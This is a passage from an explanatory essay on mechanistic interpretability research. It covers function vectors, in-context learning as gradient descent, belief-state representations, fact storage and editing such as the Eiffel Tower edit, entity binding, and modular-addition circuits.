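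The two kinds of head are related, at least in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Learning to copy may help models develop the more abstract mechanism, but testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training.

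Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how several examples produce one vector. They restricted attention in Gemma 2 2B so that the final token could draw on only one example at a time, which gave a separate vector for each example. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The average cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was at least 0.925, and adding the sum to a prompt without examples produced most of the true vector's effect.

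Some examples are more informative than others. If the task is to capitalise, "7 → 7" is also consistent with plain copying, whereas "b → B" rules copying out. The function-vector heads attended more to examples that distinguished the task from alternatives, and this difference in attention grew when earlier examples could influence how the model represented later ones.

Function vectors contain information about the format and language of the prompts they came from, as well as the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models using open-ended prompts in two languages and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to vectors for the same relation from multiple-choice prompts. In a test where Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty", a vector for opposites from French prompts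 raised the probability of the beginnings of French opposites, while one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points.

Other heads represented the relation in much the same way whatever the format. A vector built from them raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when it came from English prompts, 54 from French prompts and 35 from multiple-choice prompts. But such vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors from prompts in the matching format, and they did very little when the prompt had no examples. The models seem to contain a fairly abstract representation of oppositeness, but it is not the main cause of their few-shot answers.

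Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function in a computer program, which lets one part of the program call a procedure without containing it. They trace this idea to Alonzo Church's lambda calculus of 1936. Adding the vector in the last layers has little effect, so later layers presumably still have to carry out the procedure, and researchers can't tell from the vector how those layers get from "clean" to "dirty". This resembles the Eiffel Tower experiment in that researchers can change which procedure runs without being able to read it.

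These experiments also use tasks that the model could have learned in training, such as giving opposites, capitals and translations. The examples indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. Function vectors therefore explain much of how a model selects a familiar task and passes that choice to its later layers, but not how it could learn a function that is new to it.

### One step of gradient descent

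Most research on how transformers learn new functions from a prompt uses small transformers trained only on numbers. Each prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a rule y = w·x, then one more x whose y the transformer has to predict. Each prompt uses a new random w, so the transformer can't store the rule in its weights.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found that a single attention layer can learn such a rule if it has no softmax. The usual way to find w is to minimise the squared error on the examples:

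L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the new x is

w₁·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Suppose an attention head uses xᵢ as the key for each example, yᵢ as the value, and the new x as the query. Without softmax, the head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query and sums the results, which gives Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). If the output matrix multiplies this by η/N, the head's output is exactly the prediction after one step.

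One step of gradient descent is usually not enough to learn the rule. Suppose the rule is y = 2a + 3b and the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 5. With η/N = 0.4, w₁ = 0.4 × (7, 5) = (2.8, 2). The layer then predicts 2 for the input (0, 1) instead of 3. Additional layers can take more steps.

Researchers can build a layer that does this by hand, but training also produced one. After training on problems with ten examples in ten dimensions, the layer's predictions were almost identical to those of gradient descent, and its weights matched the hand-built ones apart from trivial rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this type can do no better than one step of gradient descent on such data. However, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) reports that a single layer fails when the distribution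 of the inputs, and not just the rule, changes from prompt to prompt.

The layer can also be described as a simple associative memory. In *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972), Teuvo Kohonen stored pairs of patterns by adding up their products, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. A single gradient descent step from zero computes the same sum, so that step alone can't show which description is right.

With more layers the two differ, but transformers also differ from plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) found that transformers' errors shrink exponentially faster than those of gradient descent, at about the rate of an iterative form of Newton's method. In its final stages, this form of Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step, while gradient descent adds a fixed number. Matching a method's speed is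 weaker evidence that a transformer uses it than matching its weights, since different algorithms can be equally fast. Newton's method would not be new either, because Günther Schulz published an iterative version for inverting matrices in 1933.

### The algorithm that a trader put forward

The best evidence for an unfamiliar algorithm comes from a harder version of the same problem, in which some prompts are much noisier than others. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with no softmax and no MLPs on prompts of 20 examples in ten dimensions. Each prompt had its own rule and its own unknown noise level σ. The transformers learned the "novel" algorithm that a trader brought up in Yudkowsky's market.

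If σ were known, the best method would be ridge regression, which shrinks the estimate of w towards zero. It multiplies the ordinary least-squares estimate by about n/(n + σ²), where n is the number of examples. For 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 when σ is 1 and 0.44 when σ is 5. The transformer has to find a suitable factor without being given σ.

Vladymyrov and colleagues mainly analysed a restricted version with only four adjustable numbers per layer, which worked about as well as the full one in most tests. Each layer updates every example as follows:

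x ← x + ω₁Sx + ω₂yα

y ← y + ω₃(α·x) + ω₄λy

Here S is the sum of xxᵀ over the examples, α is the sum of yx, and λ is the sum of y². The ω₃ term is the gradient step from before, and the ω₁ term corrects for the inputs varying more in some directions than in others. The ω₄ term multiplies y by 1 + ω₄λ. Noise makes λ larger, so a negative ω₄ shrinks the predictions more on noisy prompts. The ω₂ term changes x so that the next gradient step is smaller when the examples fit a straight line badly.

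Across several layers the updates also resemble gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running total u of past gradients:

u ← (1 − β)u + gradient

w ← w − ηu

In the transformer's version, matrices replace β and η, and the update of w contains an extra gradient term.

With four layers, the transformers beat ridge regression with a standard noise estimate whenever the maximum noise level σ was 4 or more. With five or more layers, they matched or beat a version of ridge regression with two additional settings tuned for each problem. A conventional procedure that estimated the noise and the rule by gradient descent needed about 100 steps to match ridge regression with the standard estimate.

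Each ingredient predates 2006. Boris Polyak introduced momentum in *Some Methods of Speeding Up the Convergence of Iteration Methods* (1964), and in 1975 Arthur Hoerl, Robert Kennard and Kent Baldwin proposed using the estimated noise to set the strength of the ridge regression penalty. But a new combination of known parts can still count as something not known in 2006, and nobody has pointed to an earlier method with exactly these updates.

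A more serious doubt is how much of the algorithm came from training. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of every linear transformer maintains a linear regression model, whatever its weights. The engineers' choice of architecture therefore fixed the general form of the algorithm, and training set the weights. Finding weights that work together across layers is still an achievement, but a smaller one than inventing an optimiser from scratch.

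More recent theory still relies on simplified transformers. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses classification instead of regression and explains why one layer is often too few. To reach the best possible accuracy, the transformer has to repeatedly multiply the class average by the data's covariance matrix and combine the results with the original average, which takes more layers. Numerical analysts have built solutions from such repeated products since the 1950s.

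Nobody appears to have found any of these optimisers inside a full language model. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared how LLaMA-7B behaves after reading examples in its prompt with how it behaves after gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which reading examples has the same effect as training on them. A few layers of an LLM might still fit a small internal model by gradient descent, which would be much harder to detect.

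### Beliefs about a hidden state

Examples in a prompt are also evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning uses this evidence, with each example making some possible sources of the text more probable and others less. A model that did this would need to track a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden condition that could have produced the text so far.

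Adam Shai and colleagues looked for such beliefs in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers on hidden Markov sources, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. The transformer receives only the tokens. A very simple source of this type emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle should update like this:

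| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the second row, a first token of 1 is twice as likely to come from the fixed 1 as from the random bit, which is 1 only half the time. If b is the belief before a token arrives, the general rule for the belief after it is

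new bⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ P(token and move to j, given i) / P(token)

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, so every possible text corresponds to a point. For one of the sources Shai and colleagues used, these points form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

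That result alone is less impressive than the pictures suggest, because for this source the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so any good predictor has to store nearly the same information. Shai and colleagues also used a source for which different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. The last two rows of the table show a small example. In both, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is certain to be 0 after 1 1 0 1 and not after 1 0. The transformer distinguished such beliefs, although the researchers had to combine several layers to read them. It had therefore learned to track more than it needed to predict the next token, even though its training scored only next-token predictions.

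A linear fit does not show how the transformer calculates a belief. The rule above processes one token at a time, but attention handles all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what a transformer can do under that restriction. The first attention layer adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token to get an approximate belief, which later layers refine. Their theory predicted the attention weights and the shape of the intermediate representations in some detail, which is better evidence of a mechanism than the fit alone.

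The new finding is that next-token training produces this representation, which would itself have been familiar to earlier researchers. In *The Entropy of Functions of Finite-State Markov Chains* (1957), David Blackwell treated a belief about a hidden Markov process as a moving point. Ruslan Stratonovich developed the theory of updating such beliefs in *Conditional Markov Processes* (1960). Shai and colleagues took their prediction from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989). This theory groups together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the future.

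These experiments also depend on knowing the source. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English, so nobody can calculate a perfect reader's beliefs and compare an LLM's activations with them. The closest result in full language models is the one where a random walk on a grid generated the prompt and the activations took on the grid's shape. The model had inferred a hidden structure from its context, but a map of the grid is simpler than a belief that changes with every token.

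## How facts are recalled and attached to the right thing

In-context learning uses information in the prompt. When someone asks a model where the Eiffel Tower is, the prompt usually doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get "Paris" from its weights. About two thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its MLP layers, and researchers looked for facts there first.

### MLP layers as a memory

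One can write an MLP layer as a lookup table. Leaving out the biases,

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here x is the residual stream at one position and f is the nonlinear function. Each neuron has a key kᵢ, the pattern it responds to, and a value vᵢ, the list of numbers it adds to the stream. If x matches one key well and the others badly, the output is roughly a multiple of that key's value. Training fixes these keys and values, whereas an attention head computes new ones for every text. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's designers had already pointed out this interpretation.

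Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined the keys and values in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 pieces of text that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the texts often just ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

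The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the output matrix to find the token with the highest score. In the upper layers, this token was the next word in the key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but leaves most values unexplained, and in the lower layers the rate was close to zero.

The table also doesn't store one fact per row. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and a typical text activated hundreds of rows in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's combined output was not the top token for any single row. Pentti Kanerva described a very similar memory in *Sparse Distributed Memory* (1988). Kanerva's memory has many fixed addresses. A query activates all the addresses that are close enough to it, and the memory returns the sum of their contents.

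### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The experiment at the start of Yudkowsky's market description comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. They first tried to locate facts by a form of patching called causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In a normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the starting numbers for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In a third run they keep the noise but restore one internal activation to its normal value. If the probability recovers to, say, 0.4, that activation carries much of the missing information. They repeat this at every token and layer. (To trace the MLPs, they restore the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once.)

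Across 1,000 facts, restoring activations had a large effect in two places. One was at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, which is unsurprising. The other was at the last token of the subject, which comes before the words that specify which property of the subject is needed. Much of the effect at the subject token depended on MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs recall properties of the subject, and that attention heads later carry the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

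They then edited a fact by changing a single matrix W, the one that turns an MLP's neuron activations into its output. The new fact needs a key and a value. The key k* is the list of neuron activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over texts with different openings. The value v* is an MLP output that makes the model complete the sentence with "Rome", which the researchers find by gradient descent. The new matrix is

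W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C records how the neuron activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The added part is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one change, the simplest kind of change to a whole matrix.

The formula also predicts side effects. Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. An unrelated subject then receives 30% of the change if its key has an inner product of 0.3 with k*, and none if its key is perpendicular to k*.

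Researchers inserted 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. When the researchers instead used ordinary further training to teach GPT-J the new fact, that figure fell to 10.3%. After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with "the Vatican".

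### A good place to edit is not where the fact is

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this connection for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

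Tracing results barely helped predict how well edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At the layer that Meng and colleagues had used, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit. Tracing located many facts outside the usual range of layers, but edits within that range still changed them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute.

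So a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored. Tracing may still correctly locate information about the subject at a given moment, but that need not be where a new signal would have the most influence.

### Does the model now know that the tower is in Rome?

*But is it really in Rome?*, a set of informal experiments mostly on GPT-2, found that the edit works only if the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". When prompted about a famous tower in Rome, the edited model names the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it can still name the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, after an edit that changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the model still gave French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

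The key-value account explains this well. The edit attaches a new value to the key that the words "Eiffel Tower" produce, and a description of the tower produces a different key. Meng and colleagues say that changing both "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits. The same one-sidedness also appears when models learn facts through training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements of the form "A is B" about invented people and found that the models could not produce A when given B.

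Edits can also affect facts they were not meant to change, as expected from the formula. After a model was edited to say that cheddar comes from something other than milk, it also gave "milk" a lower probability for other cheeses. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Barack Obama is from" with "Rome" when a sentence about the Louvre came first.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual tests of model editing had been too easy. They used six editing methods to correct Llama 2's wrong answers to questions. The success rate was about 96% on standard tests, but only 38.5% when the model had to produce the answers unaided (58.5% for the method of Meng and colleagues). In the standard tests, the model was given each correct token of the answer before it predicted the next, so a model that should answer "Horacio Coppola" could get credit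 for "Coppola" after being given "Horacio". The tests also ignored anything the model wrote beyond the expected length of the answer. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in succession, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on Llama 3 by adding the word "not" to prompts. After an edit that changed Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On three of four datasets, it gave the edited answer in 52% to 89% of such cases. On the fourth, it did so in only 4% to 8%, but the edits there were also less successful. Editing may not be the only cause, since Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported in 2020 that earlier language models often gave the same completion for "Birds can" and "Birds cannot".

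A second test avoids that problem. The researchers asked an edited Qwen model whether the new statement was true or false. On one dataset, the editing methods had produced the new answer in 65% to 94% of cases, but the model answered the true-or-false question correctly only 27% to 37% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the old fact probably still influenced the answer. These edits mostly taught the model what to write after a certain name.

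### How a familiar name can lead to a made-up answer

A model also needs a way to avoid answering when its memory contains nothing useful. Javier Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They found some features active on the names of well-known players, films, cities and songs, and others active on unfamiliar names. Steering with a feature for unfamiliar names made the model decline to answer questions about famous people, while steering with one for familiar names made it invent facts about unfamiliar people.

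Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name activates features that signal a known answer, and these suppress the default ones. This allows the model to answer "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Nothing suppresses the default features when the question is about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, so the model answers that it doesn't know. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

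This mechanism can fail without any intervention, because the model may recognize a name but not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. His name had suppressed the default refusal, and the model then gave a plausible answer. This explains why the model answered, but not how it chose that paper. Some false answers also have other causes, since a model that learned a common misconception in training would repeat it even if the mechanism worked perfectly.

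Psychologists had already described how people, as in the Karpathy case, can mistake familiarity with a question for knowledge of its answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and decide very quickly whether they could recall an answer or would have to calculate it. People often thought they could recall the answer to a new problem if they had seen its numbers many times with a different operation.

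### Who has the key?

When a model reads "Ann has the key. Bob has the map," it has to connect each person with the right object, and stored facts don't help it do this. Making these connections is called binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, gives one account of how it works. Traders in Yudkowsky's market argued about this research.

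Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to the activations for each person and object. Let p₁ and p₂ be the tags for people, and q₁ and q₂ the matching tags for objects:

| Token | Ordinary activation | After swapping the object tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Ann + p₁ | Ann + p₁ |
| key | key + q₁ | key + q₂ |
| Bob | Bob + p₂ | Bob + p₂ |
| map | map + q₂ | map + q₁ |
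| Answer to "Ann has the" | key | map |

To answer, the model finds Ann's tag and the object whose tag matches it. The swap tests this explanation. A researcher can estimate q₂ − q₁ by averaging the difference between the activations at the second and first objects over many texts. Adding this estimate to the activation at "key" and subtracting it from the one at "map" should exchange the objects' tags. The sentence and the identity of each object stay the same, but the model's answer changes from the key to the map. Swapping the people's tags as well restores the original answer.

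Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, Llama and Pythia. The tags contain no information about keys or people, so tags estimated from one set of names work on another. According to their abstract, the tags form a continuous space in which nearby tags are harder to distinguish.

Adding tags works only because the model keeps a separate activation for each token. If it added all four activations together, the total would contain Ann, Bob, key, map and all four tags, but it would be the same whether Ann had the key or the map. Smolensky wanted to store the whole structure in a single state, so he designed his tensor products to avoid this problem. A transformer can use a simpler code because it spreads the structure across several activations.

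### Looking back in a story

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied a harder case in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither necessarily knows what the other did. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model what each character believed was in a container.

The model gives each character and each object a tag for its order in the story. At the word "beer", it brings together the tags for the first character, Bob, and the first object, the bottle. If the question is what Bob believes about the bottle, the words "Bob" and "bottle" supply the same two tags, and an attention head can use them to find the matching place in the story. It retrieves another tag from there, for the first drink, and a second search uses that tag to fetch the word "beer". The researchers call each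 search a lookback. Their evidence comes from patching the tags separately from the words, as in the key-and-map example.

If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model also creates a tag for the relation between observer and observed, which lets it use what Bob did to answer a question about Carla's beliefs. The model must do more than remember which words occurred together, because the same actions lead to different answers depending on who saw them. The test stories follow a strict template, however, while a character in real fiction may learn something from a hint, a lie or a noise in the next room. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used broadly similar test stories to study children's understanding of false beliefs in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983).

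Order tags become unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger examined nine models on ten binding tasks. Given a list such as "Ann loves pie, Bob loves ham, Carl loves jam" and the question "Who loves ham?", a model can look for the person in the second position. With many pairs, this position signal remained fairly good at the beginning and end of the list but became imprecise in the middle. The models also used "ham" itself to find its partner, and a direct pointer to the answer. The pointer is useful because each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes "Bob", "ham" has not yet appeared, so the model cannot label Bob as the one who loves ham, but at "ham" it can store a reference back to Bob.

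The researchers distinguished the three methods by patching in activations for which each method predicted a different answer. A formula combining all three reproduced the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. This limits the earlier account without refuting it, because swapping tags may work in a list of two even if other methods take over in a list of twenty.

### What older systems already had

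Symbolic programs could represent all of these relations, including beliefs, as in believes(Bob, contains(bottle, beer)). Connectionists had proposed ways for networks to do the same. Besides Smolensky's products, the closest precursor is *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning* (1993) by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde. In their network, the units for a role and for whoever fills it fire at the same moment within a repeating cycle. Like a binding vector, that moment is an arbitrary tag, and tags that are too close together are hard to distinguish.

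Even the blurring of middle positions in a long list has a precedent in research on human memory. Richard Henson's *Short-Term Memory for Serial Order* (1998) proposes that people code an item's position by its closeness to the start and end of a list, which leaves the middle positions least distinct.

These schemes were probably all known in 2006. Researchers have since learned which of them training produces, and that a model may use several at once. Nobody designed the tags, and one could not have predicted from Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network that an LLM adds its tags to separate token activations or switches methods as a list gets longer.

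### Directions to the moved tower

Yudkowsky objected that the Eiffel Tower experiment did not explain how GPT-J uses the fact. Meng and colleagues did test the edited model with a question about how to get to the tower from Berlin. Its answer was a train from Berlin Hauptbahnhof to "Rome Centrale", taking about 5 hours and 50 minutes. The destination had correctly changed to Rome, even though the researchers had chosen the new value using a sentence about the tower's location, not a request for directions. But Rome's main station is called Termini, and the real journey takes more than twice as long.

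The answer has at least two explanations. The model may have retrieved the tower's new location and passed it to a general procedure for planning a journey. Or the edit may have put a strong signal for "Rome" into the stream, which filled the gap in a familiar kind of sentence about trains. The Obama example shows that such a signal can appear where it makes no sense, so the second explanation is a serious possibility. The Dallas experiment showed a later step using a retrieved U.S. state to find its capital, but a journey needs a starting point, a route and a means of transport that fit together. Researchers have not traced how a model combines a fact with that much other knowledge.

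## How models add and count

Arithmetic is easier to trace in a model than recalling where a tower is, because every answer is right or wrong and mathematicians already know many ways to reach it. So some of the most complete explanations in interpretability are of addition. The most detailed one describes a very small transformer that can only add.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 55 = 125, so the answer is 12. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so the input contains no digits and nothing to indicate that 71 comes after 70. They trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

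### A clock with 113 hours

The trained network places the numbers around several circles. On each circle, a step from one number to the next is a turn by the angle w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network looks up a and b in its table of starting numbers and gets their positions on each circle, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). It then adds the two angles by means of the identities

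cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

and gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 70 + 55 at frequency 14, where each step is a turn of 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 70 is at 242.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.468 and a sine of −0.884. The number 55 is at 293.1 degrees, with a cosine of 0.392 and a sine of −0.920. The identities give

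cosine of the sum = (−0.468)(0.392) − (−0.884)(−0.920) = −0.997

sine of the sum = (−0.884)(0.392) + (−0.468)(−0.920) = 0.08

These are the cosine and sine of 175.2 degrees, which is where 12 lies on this circle. The network doesn't have to divide by 113, because numbers that differ by 113 lie at the same point on the circle.

One circle isn't enough, though. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to almost exactly one full turn, so at frequency 14 the wrong answer 20 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. With equal weights (the trained network's differ somewhat), the totals for a few candidates are:

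| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 13 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak together only at 12, the right answer. Of the wrong answers, 28 has the highest score, well below the score for 12.

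The identities require the network to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do this. In two of the four heads, the weight on a is roughly ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave of a single frequency, and b gets the remaining weight. If v(a) and v(b) are what the head copies from the two positions, its output is

(v(a) + v(b))/2 + (g(a) − g(b)) × (v(a) − v(b))

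Multiplying out the brackets gives terms such as g(a)v(b), which are the products used in the identities. The MLP neurons produce more of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from such products at one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. This explanation did much better in testing than the one for the Mary-and-John circuit, and most of what it left out was noise.

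The explanation also accounted for grokking, the sudden improvement seen during training. The network got its training sums right early but failed on new ones for thousands of passes through the data before it improved. The researchers tracked the five frequencies and found that the circular method had been growing gradually since about pass 1,400, alongside memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only after pass 9,400, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

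Four more training runs produced the same method with different frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, so the method does not depend on the transformer's design.

### The Clock and the Pizza

But small changes in a transformer's design can lead it to learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention weights in some of them, so that the heads could no longer multiply. These networks still learned to add, using what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. They use the name Clock for the method that Nanda and colleagues found.

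Pizza starts with the same circles but takes the average of the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the average of 12 and 4. The average of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and their averages all lie on the line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the average is on. In general, the average is

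cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The angle in the second factor is half of what the network needs. Doubling it also makes the two ends of each line coincide. The network can double an angle t approximately without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for each candidate c is then about

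|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes Pizza's scores close to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The average of 11 and 5, for example, is at the centre, which is on every line, so the network needs other circles to get such sums right. The Clock's scores don't depend on a − b, so this difference can be used to tell the methods apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75.4%. That circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

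Other networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular number representations, and among those with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks added. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that even for Pizza, Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling step by running every possible input, without explaining how the neurons perform it.

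Later work explains how the neurons together produce the right sum. Suppose a neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)), where w is the neuron's frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts, and the neuron adds this activation times cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) to the score of each candidate sum c. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes these contributions as votes, each biased by the neuron's frequency and shifts. The biases cancel if the shifts vary enough across neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with random shifts, the probability that the network gives the right sum approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

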